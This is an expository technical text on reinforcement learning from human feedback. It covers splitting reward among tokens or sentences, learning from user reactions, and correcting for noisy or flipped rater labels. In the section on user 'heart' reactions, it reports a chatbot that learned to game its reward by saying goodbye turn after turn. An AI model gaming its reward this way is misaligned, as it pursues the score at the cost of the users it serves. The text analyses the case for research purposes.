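A developer can assign credit to smaller parts of an answer while fitting the reward model, for example by collecting ratings of single sentences. Or she can leave the reward model unchanged and divide its score among the words during policy training.

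Dividing the score needs no new ratings, but it adds no information about what people want. If the reward model has wrongly learned that raters like long answers, even a perfect division of its score will credit the padding.

The four methods below all divide the score during policy training. The first two build mainly on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which predates GRPO. PPO normally places the whole score on the last token and trains a second network to predict the score from unfinished text. These predictions already provide some credit assignment, though Zhang notes that researchers still debate how good they are.

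### Splitting by attention

A reward model built on a transformer calculates *attention weights*, which determine how much each token contributes to the internal representation of another. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use them as credit weights. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), works as follows:

1. Score the finished answer as usual, which gives a total $R$.
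2. Take the attention weights that the last layer used to produce this score, and average them over the layer's parallel attention heads.
3. Rescale the weights of the answer's tokens so that they add up to 1.
4. Give token $i$ the reward $\alpha_i R$, where $\alpha_i$ is its weight.

The model has already calculated the weights, so splitting the reward takes almost no extra computation. A developer can also combine the split reward with the usual reward on the last token. Both methods keep the total reward the same, so they leave the best policy unchanged, as RUDDER's division of a return does.

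Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training in three settings. However, attention weights are never negative, so every token gets a reward with the same sign as the total. A false sentence in a well-rated answer therefore gets a positive reward, and it gets the largest reward if the model attended to it most.

### Splitting by changes in the score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the reward model's scoring layer to its internal state after every token instead of only after the last. This gives a running score, and each token is worth the change it causes:

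$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

This is RUDDER's method with the existing reward model in place of a specially trained network. The token rewards add up to the score of the full answer minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every answer to that prompt, so the ranking of the answers doesn't change.

Unlike attention weights, these differences can be negative, so a false sentence can receive negative credit even in a good answer. But the reward model was trained to match ratings only at the end of finished answers. Its running score may fall at the fragment "Basil survives" simply because the sentence is incomplete.

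Li and colleagues compared RED with ordinary PPO on question answering (the Nectar dataset) and on summaries of online posts (TL;DR), starting from three models. They measured the average score from the reward model and asked GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with its answers before reinforcement learning. The last two columns show the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses in these comparisons.

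| Task and starting model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, RED | GPT-4 wins minus losses, PPO | GPT-4 wins minus losses, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.46 | 3.48 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA 3 | 3.97 | 5.63 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.16 | 4.50 | +6.5 | +5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.22 | 0.22 | +15.0 | +33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA 3 | 1.88 | 1.99 | +59.5 | +57.0 |
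| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.62 | 1.67 | +31.0 | +44.0 |

RED got the higher reward score every time, though its lead was only 0.004 for summaries with LLaMA. GPT-4 judged it clearly better in three cases and about equal in the other three. So RED helps a policy get a higher reward score, but another judge doesn't always prefer the resulting answers.

### Splitting by sentence, then by token

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing credit more finely does not always help. Raters mostly judge sentences, for example whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and a single token often means little by itself. If the score for the whole answer is noisy, dividing it among hundreds of tokens can amplify the noise.

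Their method therefore divides the score among sentences first:

1. Replace one sentence with several variants and score the answer again each time.
2. Record how much the score changed and how far the sentence's meaning moved, measured on the language model's internal representation of it.
3. Fit a vector $v_i$ to these records, which gives the direction and strength of the sentence's influence on the score.
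4. Calculate each sentence's share with a formula from bargaining theory, which aims to prevent one sentence from taking all the credit.
5. Divide each sentence's share among its tokens, using weights from a small network that trains alongside the policy.

The shares add up to the original score. Chen and colleagues report that training is more stable and that the resulting answers match human preferences about as well as those from competing methods. The method requires extra runs of the reward model, 40 of them for an answer with ten sentences and four variants of each.

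The bargaining formula can ignore whether a sentence raises or lowers the score. It sets positive numbers $\beta_i$ and utilities $u_i$ so that $u_i\beta_i = 1$, and gives each sentence a share proportional to $u_i$. If the sentences influence the score in unrelated ways, the vectors $v_i$ are at right angles and $u_i = |v_i|^2\beta_i$. Combining the two equations gives $u_i = |v_i|$, which measures only how strongly a sentence affects the score.

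### Splitting by measured influence

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the drop in the score when a blank token replaces it. Measuring this directly would take one run of the reward model per token, so they estimate all the influences at once from the gradient:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_{\text{blank}})$$

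Here $e_i$ is the vector that represents token $i$ inside the reward model. The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly between the two tokens' vectors, which may not hold because replacing a word is not a small change.

Wu and colleagues start from a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. Every token in a step receives the whole step score, $R_s$, plus a share of another $0.5R_s$ in proportion to the size of its influence, $|I_i|$. This doesn't preserve the total, so the guarantee that covers the other three splits doesn't apply. Like the bargaining formula, it ignores the direction of the influence. A version they tried that took the direction into account did worse.

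On seven sets of mathematics problems, the method raised one model's average accuracy from 48.0% to 53.8%. But the policies it was compared with learned only from whether the final answer was correct, without step scores, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing credit among tokens. Giving credit to a mistake within a correct step is also less of a problem in mathematics, where such a step is unlikely to contain a serious mistake, than in advice, where a paragraph can easily be good overall but wrong in one sentence.

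### A correct total with the wrong shares

Suppose the reward model gives an answer about basil a total score of 0.8. The running score rises by 0.6 for the sentence on sunlight and by 0.5 for watering, falls by 0.8 for the false claim about frost, and rises by 0.5 for pinching off flowers. Suppose also that the frost sentence gets 40% of the attention, and that the size of each change measures the sentence's influence.

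| Split | Sunlight | Watering | Frost (false) | Pinching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Attention | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Bargaining between sentences | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.80 (rounded) |
| Changes in the running score | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

All four splits preserve the total, but only the last penalises the false sentence, and two give it the largest reward. Training can still correct this, because answers without the frost claim would earn a higher total. But that means learning from differences between answers, which the split was supposed to make unnecessary.

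The guarantee about the best policy is therefore little help in predicting what a policy learns in a limited amount of training. The attention split, ordinary PPO and RED all have the same best policy, but when Li and colleagues trained policies on the question-answering task with LLaMA, the attention split reached a reward score of −0.43, against 1.46 for ordinary PPO and 3.48 for RED.

A good result doesn't prove that the shares are right either. Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards, as large as the normal variation between them, and corrected the last token so that the total stayed the same. Training still worked better than when the whole score was on the last token. This is reassuring for developers who use the method, but it means they can't treat an improved policy as evidence that the method found the words that mattered.

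To find out what caused the person's rating, the developer has to change a sentence and show her the new version of the answer. Scoring the new version with the reward model only shows what caused the model's score. Changing one sentence at a time can also mislead. If the answer makes the frost claim twice, removing either sentence leaves the claim in place, so neither sentence appears to matter much.

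For agents that act in the world, Zhang proves that even the full text of their runs can leave open whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose an agent restarts a server whenever it is overloaded and leaves it alone otherwise, the records don't mention the load, and every run succeeds. Perhaps the restarts rescued the overloaded server and would have been harmless at other times. Or perhaps the server would have recovered anyway, and a restart under normal load would have caused a failure. On average, restarting helps in the first case and harms in the second, but both cases produce the same records. To tell them apart, the developer has to return the server to its earlier state and try the other action.

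### Asking people to label sentences or steps

The direct remedy is to ask the rater which sentence was wrong. A single mark on the frost sentence would show where the error was, which was unclear from the four basil answers.

A simple example illustrates how much such labels help. Suppose answers have ten sentences, each sentence has a 10% chance of containing a fault that lowers the rating by one point, and raters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. To learn the effect of one sentence by comparing ratings of whole answers, a developer has to average out both the rater's error, with a variance of 0.25, and the faults in the other nine sentences, with a variance of 9 × 0.09 = 0.81. With a label on the sentence itself, only the rater's error remains. The developer would therefore need about four times as many whole-answer ratings as labels on that sentence for the same precision,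 so labelling every sentence is more efficient if it takes less than about four times as long as rating the answer.

Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which finer rewards produced better language models, but add that this approach needs far more detailed human feedback. Li and colleagues call such datasets labour-intensive, and Wu and colleagues consider labels for single tokens unaffordable on a large scale. All three groups offer methods that avoid such labels, so they have some interest in stressing the cost. None compares the cost of sentence labels with the cost of enough extra whole-answer ratings to achieve the same result.

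Sentence labels also miss some faults. If medical advice leaves out an important warning, the rater has no sentence to mark. Two sentences can each be true but contradict the rest of the answer, or an answer can be correct throughout but far too long. Developers should therefore also collect an overall rating.

Detailed human labels can also be used to test how a method splits one rating across turns or sentences, which takes fewer labels than training on them. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) compares learned rewards for single turns with human labels on 64 turns and reports high consistency. These were the 32 best and 32 worst turns, which are the easiest to tell apart. A random sample of a few hundred turns or sentences would be a harder test and still require little labeling.

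### Hearts and thumbs from real users

Users of a deployed product give ratings without being paid, but they choose when. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model from reactions to Meta's chatbot. Users could press and hold a message and choose a heart, called a Love Reaction. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts on a user's first day better predicted whether the user would still be active in the second week.

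Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, but the million training examples were chosen so that 10% had one. Each example consisted of up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the chatbot's reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. A language model with 8 billion parameters learned from these examples to predict the probability of a heart. Because hearts were much more common in training than in real use, the model's probabilities are too high. A prediction of 10% corresponds to a real rate of about 0.1%, but this doesn't affect how the model ranks replies.

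Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score predicted the change in the rate at which users gave hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95. Han and colleagues then trained chatbots on a mixture of this reward and rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
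|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The last column results from a credit assignment error. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to receive one. Some of these hearts were probably thanks for the whole conversation, but they were recorded as ratings of the farewell message. The reward model's input included the earlier turns, but the policy could change only the next reply, and the easiest way to make that reply resemble one with a heart was to say goodbye. In some conversations, the most strongly trained chatbot said goodbye turn after turn.

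A late thumbs-down can also leave it unclear which turn the user is rating. Suppose a chatbot recommends a setting on its second turn, and the user discovers on the sixth that the setting doesn't exist. If she clicks the thumbs-down under the latest message, the product records her complaint against the wrong turn. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have difficulty distinguishing feedback on the latest reply from feedback on something earlier.

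They tested a related problem with an existing dataset of human comparisons. They kept one answer from each pair, labelled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 if not, and trained a reward model on these single answers. This model was only 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. This is good evidence that developers can train reward models without paired answers. The test doesn't address late feedback, because every label still belonged to the right answer.

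### Users who give no feedback

Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as 0, although many of those users must have been satisfied. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct for this. In their example, a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is inclined to copy things in that situation. People often copy factual answers into a document, but they rarely copy small talk, even when they enjoyed it.

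Write $p$ for the probability that the user likes an answer and $a$ for the probability that she would copy an answer she liked. If she does not copy it, the probability that she liked it anyway is

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1-a)}{1-pa}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.5 for both a factual answer and a chatty reply, but $a$ is 0.6 for the factual answer and 0.05 for the chatty reply. Silence then lowers the probability that the user liked the factual answer to 0.29, but lowers it only to 0.49 for the chatty reply. Training counts the uncopied factual answer as 29% liked and 71% disliked, instead of labeling it 0. Two small networks estimate $p$ and $a$ for each answer, and training alternates between updating them and recalculating these percentages.

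Wang and colleagues prove that the correction is unbiased if these percentages are right. But the records show only how often users copy, which is $p \times a$. If users copy 30% of a certain kind of answer, they may like half of them and copy 60% of those, or like 30% and copy all of those. Both explanations fit the records equally well, so the choice between them depends on the design of the networks and where their training starts. In their experiments, the method recovered preferences well from fully rated datasets in which some ratings had been artificially hidden, but real users may leave out feedback in different patterns.

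A developer can get the missing information by asking a small random sample of users whether they liked an answer. If most of them reply, this measures $p$ directly for some answers.

### The user's next message as a rating

A user who never rates an answer may still reveal what they thought of it in their next message. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) use these reactions to train customer-service agents. They treat everything the agent does between two user messages as one segment and assign the user's reaction to the segment just before it.

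A confirmation counts as +1, and so does providing information that the agent asked for. A vague reply counts as 0, while a request for clarification or an objection counts as −1. A change of mind also counts as −1, even though it may have nothing to do with the agent. For run $k$ and segment $q$, the advantage is

$$A_{k,q} = A_k + 0.5\,\frac{f_{k,q} - \text{mean}(f_q)}{\text{sd}(f_q)}$$

where $A_k$ is the usual advantage, based on whether the agent completed the task, and $f_{k,q}$ is the reaction. The mean and standard deviation are taken over other runs of the same task at the same point in the conversation.

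Across nine sets of tasks, the average success rate rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the average of three training runs. In a separate test with one run per setting, Zhao and colleagues deliberately misfiled the reactions.

| Use of the reactions | Average success | Success on telecom tasks |
|---|---|---|
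| Filed under the segment just before | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Moved by one segment | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Random | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Sign reversed | 15.1% | 17.1% |
| Not used | 34.7% | 30.3% |

A timing error of a single segment removed the whole benefit. The exact figures are uncertain because each comes from only one run, but the telecom results differ by far more than runs varied in the main experiment.

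Performance improved most on the telecom tasks, probably because the user operates the phone herself and can report whether an instruction worked. In other tasks, much of the work happens in a database the user can't see, so her reaction contains less information about it. The larger model did worse on two of the three sets of retail tasks when it also learned from reactions.

Another language model simulated all the users in these experiments and labelled its own reactions as it wrote them. With real users, a developer would have to infer the label from the text, and people don't always react to the latest segment. However, users sometimes say what they are reacting to. If a user writes "the setting you told me to change doesn't exist", a program could use her message to assign her thumbs-down to the turn that recommended the setting.

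## Training on ratings that are sometimes wrong

A rating can be matched to the right stretch of behaviour and still be wrong, because the rater misread the answer, hit the wrong button or stopped paying attention. The simplest model of such mistakes leaves out their causes and gives every binary label the same probability ε, the flip rate, of being reversed, whatever the two options are.

### What random flips do to the reward model

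Let $P$ be the probability that a rater, on careful reflection, prefers A to B. The data show "A" if she preferred A and no flip occurred, or if she preferred B and a flip did:

$$P_{\text{obs}} = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P)$$

Suppose the correct label favors A over B with probability $P = 0.9$, and each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The recorded label then favors A with probability $P_{\text{obs}} = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$. The Bradley–Terry model converts a probability into a reward gap of $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, so the fitted gap between A and B shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. A still scores higher than B, and would for any flip rate below one half, because $P_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(P-\tfrac12)$ stays positive.

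Large gaps shrink more than small ones. No observed probability can exceed $1-\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ a gap of 4.60 ($P = 0.99$) shrinks to 1.35, less than a third, while a gap of 0.41 ($P = 0.6$) only shrinks to 0.24. This can change which policy looks best. Suppose raters prefer good answers to decent ones 90% of the time, and decent answers to terrible ones 99% of the time. One policy always writes decent answers. Another writes good answers 65% of the time and terrible ones 35% of the time. By the correct gaps, the second policy earns 0.18 less on average. By the fitted gaps, it earns 0.21 more. (This assumes that raters never compared good answers directly with terrible ones.)

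Accuracy tests don't reveal this problem, because they only check whether the reward model ranks two answers correctly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones, so roughly a quarter were wrong, and a reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench test fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. With only random labels, it was 53.2%, close to chance. The harm to trained policies can be greater. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flipped labels can cut a language model's win rate by 30%.

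### How often raters agree

Developers usually don't know the flip rate, but they can measure how often two ratings of the same pair agree. If the pair has a clear right answer and each rating flips independently, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 10 people to repeat some of their own comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. On average, two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and they agreed more often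 on reports about law than on reports about the arts. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs of answers, with ties allowed.

| Ratings compared | Agreement | Flip rate this would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Same people, three days apart | 68.0% | 0.20 |
| Same people, slight preferences only | 58.6% | 0.29 |
| Different experts, research reports | 71.4% | 0.17 |
| Different people, chatbot answers | Nearly 80% | About 0.11 |

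In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, choosing from more than two labels, and all five agreed on only about 25% of turns.

The implied flip rate is lower than the disagreement rate because either rater may have made the error. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, cite 25% disagreement among labellers in support of error rates between 5% and 38%. That disagreement rate corresponds to a flip rate of 15% under the formula.

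Even this figure may be too high. The Bradley–Terry model already predicts that raters will disagree about close pairs, and people with different standards can disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels with the Bradley–Terry formula alone, and 33.6% of them favored the option with the lower reward. A developer who counted these as flips would account for the same uncertainty twice. But the implied rate is too low if raters share a misconception. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

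Agreement between raters doesn't set a limit on a model's accuracy either. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its experts' 71.4% agreement rate as a practical ceiling for any model trained on the labels, and concludes that its model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. But the three experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, and a model that predicted the majority's choice would match all three on those pairs and two of the three on the rest. It would therefore match a randomly chosen expert about 86% of the time, so the paper's model may owe its errors more to its own limitations than to the experts.

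A better way to measure slips is to mix in some pairs with an obvious answer and count how often raters get them wrong. This has the same weakness as planting events at known times to measure the lag, because people make fewer mistakes on obvious cases than on difficult ones.

### Correcting the loss

Once the developer has an estimate of ε, she can change the loss so that flips cancel out on average. Write $\ell(A)$ for the ordinary loss when the label is A, and $\ell(B)$ for the loss when it is B. The corrected loss $\hat\ell$ should average to the ordinary loss on the label the rater meant:

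$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(A) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(B) = \ell(A), \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(B) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(A) = \ell(B)$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, removes $\hat\ell(B)$. Since $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$, the result is

$$\hat\ell(A) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(A) - \varepsilon\,\ell(B)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

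In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) use this loss with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They call the method robust DPO (rDPO) and point out that the same correction works for training reward models.

Suppose the rater meant A and the model gives A a probability of 0.9. The ordinary loss is 0.105 for the label A and 2.303 for B. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the corrected losses are −0.627 and 3.035. Four labels in five are A, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105. This equals the ordinary loss without flips, so the corrected loss is *unbiased*.

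The average is right, but individual labels now have more influence, including the wrong ones. For a pair with reward gap $z = R_A - R_B$, the variance of the corrected loss is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\ell) = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,z^2$$

The factor in front of $z^2$ is 0.44 at a flip rate of 0.2, 6 at 0.4 and about 25 at 0.45. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the variance stays bounded without the division by $1-2\varepsilon$, but the useful part of the loss then shrinks by the same factor, so the noise is just as large relative to it. They estimate that a developer needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as with clean labels, or 2.8 times at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. At a flip rate of 0.5, both labels are equally likely whichever response is better, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help.

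Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. They took the true preferences from a sentiment classifier and reversed 40% of the labels at random. The table gives the average score from the same classifier, where 1 is best.

| Labels and loss | Trained directly (DPO) | Trained through a reward model (PPO) |
|---|---|---|
| No flips, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
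| 40% flips, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flips, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flips, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The test was favourable because the flips were exactly the kind the loss assumes, and the researchers had removed all pairs in which the two reviews scored almost equally. The task must also have been easy to learn, since they estimated that the 10,000 noisy training labels were equivalent to about 400 clean ones.

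### Guessing the flip rate wrongly

The proof requires the true flip rate. If the developer guesses $e$ instead, the model fits the probability

$$\hat P = \frac{P_{\text{obs}} - e}{1-2e}$$

The table returns to the first example, in which the true flip rate is 0.2 and raters choose A 74% of the time.

| Guessed flip rate | Fitted probability of A | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
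| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 0.3 | 1.10, which is impossible | Grows without limit |

A cautious developer should guess low when estimating how often ratings are wrong. If the guess is too low, the only harm is that part of the shrinkage in the reward gap remains. A guess that is too high exaggerates the gap, and once the guess exceeds the share of raters who chose B (here 26%), the loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes.

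Even with the correct flip rate $\varepsilon$, the corrected loss can push scores ever further apart in a network that can memorise single comparisons. The corrected loss equals the ordinary loss minus $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ times the score gap in the labelled direction, so for any pair that appears only once, it keeps falling as the gap widens, even if the label is wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their proof by limiting the size of the model's parameters. In practice, a developer can stop training early or penalise large scores.

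### Smoothing labels or discarding them

*Label smoothing* replaces a certain label with a hedged one. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the label A becomes 80% A and 20% B:

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(A) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(A) + \varepsilon\,\ell(B)$$

The corrected loss instead subtracts the second term and divides the result by $1-2\varepsilon$, which has the opposite effect to smoothing. The flips have already reduced 0.9 to 0.74, and smoothing reduces it further to 0.64, a gap of 0.59 instead of 2.20. However, smoothing limits memorisation because it keeps the model from becoming very confident about any single label. This may be why it helped the reward model in the film-review test, although it made direct training worse.

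A third option is to leave the labels alone and add flips to the predicted probability:

$$\ell_{\text{flip}}(A) = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P)\big]$$

where $P$ is now the model's own prediction. Christiano and colleagues did this when they assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is biased, which is true of its average value. But with enough data its minimum lies at the correct $P$, because only then does the bracket equal the observed 0.74. Nor can it run away, since the bracket never exceeds $1-\varepsilon$.

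Developers can also *discard high-loss labels*, assuming that a label to which the model gives a very low probability is probably a mistake. The table compares all five approaches when the rater meant A, the flip rate is 0.2 and the model currently gives A a probability of 0.9. A positive number means that training widens the gap in favour of A.

| Approach | Push from the label A | Push from the wrong label B | Average |
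|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | +0.10 | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| Label smoothing | −0.10 | −0.70 | −0.22 |
| Corrected loss | +0.43 | −1.23 | +0.10 |
| Flips in the predicted probability | +0.07 | −0.21 | +0.02 |
| Discarding high-loss labels | +0.10 | 0 | +0.08 |

Discarding the labels with the highest loss helps when those labels are wrong, but on a close pair it removes honest opinions. If 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, and the program drops the 30 labels with the highest loss, the remaining labels favour A by 60 to 10, which raises the preference for A from 60% to 86%. Discarding can also remove correct labels about rare situations, because these tend to have high loss when the model has been trained on few similar examples.

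Rajaram and colleagues included this approach in a test on simulated robots. They used 100 to 500 human comparisons per task and reversed some of the labels at random. One program fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, and another gradually increased the share of discarded labels up to 30%. The results below are averages of their published scores over the six main tasks.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary reward model | Discarding high-loss labels | SARA |
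|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 70.7 |

Discarding helped when at least 20% of labels were wrong and did slight harm when fewer were.

### Two methods without a flip rate

The last column shows Rajaram and colleagues' own method, SARA (Similarity as Reward Alignment), which doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model. For every comparison, it puts the preferred clip in one pile and the rejected clip in another. A network learns to summarise random halves of each pile so that summaries are similar only when they come from the same pile. The program then scores new behaviour by its similarity to the summary of all preferred clips. A few clips in the wrong pile hardly change the summary, because they have little in common with the rest of that pile.

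Across all tasks and noise levels, SARA scored 5.5 points higher than the ordinary reward model and 4.9 points higher than the version that discarded labels. Rajaram and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant, but their test treats the four noise levels of each task as independent, which overstates the evidence. SARA came last on one of the six tasks when 40% of the labels were wrong. It loses information by splitting the pairs, because a mediocre clip that beat a terrible one goes into the same preferred set as the excellent clips.

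Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, keep the Bradley–Terry model but change how the reward model calculates a score. An ordinary reward model multiplies hundreds or thousands of internal features by weights that can be positive or negative. Their model uses

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\ \Phi_k \ge 0$$

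where $\theta_k$ is how strongly answer $y$ to prompt $x$ shows quality $k$, and $\Phi_k$ is how much that quality counts in general. Both are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, so the score comes with a measure of its uncertainty. Training penalises departures from a prior that favours values near zero, so each answer activates only a few qualities and only a few qualities count.

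The prior penalizes adding a quality to the model just to explain a handful of wrong labels. Duan and colleagues report that policies exploit the resulting reward model less, and that it performs better on unfamiliar data. But the prior removes only qualities that explain little. If tired raters regularly choose the longer answer, length explains many labels, so the model is likely to keep it.

### Flips that depend on the example

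The assumption that labels are flipped at random fails when tired raters choose by length or when raters make more mistakes on difficult pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that such non-random errors are typical, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. Most tests of robust methods still flip labels at random, including those by Chowdhury and colleagues and by Rajaram and colleagues.

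Xu and colleagues give each pair its own flip probability. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), estimates it with a logistic regression:

$$\varepsilon_x = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\omega\cdot h(x)+\omega_0)}}$$

The list $h(x)$ contains the average and difference of the two answers' lengths, probabilities under the language model, and current rewards. Long answers take more effort to compare, improbable text is harder to read, and answers with similar rewards are easy to confuse. The program then replaces $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon_x$ in the loss that adds flips to the predicted probability. It first trains the flip model, then alternates between updating it and the language model.

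A pair with $\varepsilon_x = 0.5$ has no influence on training. Above 0.5, the program treats the label as more likely wrong than right and trains towards the other answer.

In the main test, a simulated rater reversed the labels of the pairs with the highest flip probabilities, which were calculated from the same kinds of features. The table shows the percentage of clean test pairs that the trained billion-parameter model ranked correctly.

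| Data | Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |
| HH_Golden | 0% | 98.9 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| HH_Golden | 20% | 83.5 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
| HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6 | 56.8 | 98.8 |

With 40% of labels reversed, correcting for random flips did worse than making no correction, while FA-DPO's performance hardly dropped. On HH_Golden, FA-DPO's answers beat the starting model's 78.6% of the time, against 54.1% for the best alternative. The gap was smaller on UltraFeedback, at 69.8% against 67.3%.

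The simulated rater gave FA-DPO an advantage. Xu and colleagues made the test harder by letting the method see only the length features, but length was still one of the causes of the flips. The results without added flips are closer to real use, because the method could respond only to mistakes already in the data. In this condition on UltraFeedback, FA-DPO ranked pairs better than the alternatives, but its answers were no better than ordinary DPO's.

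Any such method is also limited in what it can learn from labels alone. Suppose that for very long answers, raters choose the more detailed one 26% of the time. Perhaps 90% of them would prefer it on reflection, but fatigue flips 80% of their labels. Or perhaps only 10% would prefer it, and 20% of labels are flipped. Both explanations give 26%. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model learns the right preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and that the flip model learns the right probabilities if the preferences are correct. Neither proof covers the case in which both start out wrong. A developer can find out which explanation is right by having well-rested people take their time judging a sample of these pairs again.

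Other experiments confirm that methods built for one kind of noise can fail on another. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested methods on labels flipped to favour shorter answers. Once 20% of the labels were flipped, a method that models noise explicitly did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method gives less weight to doubtful pairs without modelling the noise, and its performance declined gradually as more labels were flipped.

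In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME, a program that finds and repairs suspicious labels, on simulated walking robots. When 30% of the labels for the HalfCheetah robot were wrong at random, its average return was 473. When the errors were instead in the pairs the reward model was least certain about, the return dropped to 182. Such errors are hard to detect because the model has no firm prediction for them to contradict. The Walker robot, however, did better with these errors than with random ones (498 against 363).

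Li, Kethireddy and Das also claim that methods without any noise detection usually beat RIME. Their evidence is that RIME was not the best of four methods in 94% of cases for HalfCheetah, 63% for Walker and 56% for a four-legged robot. But if all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place in 75% of cases, so only the HalfCheetah figure supports the claim.

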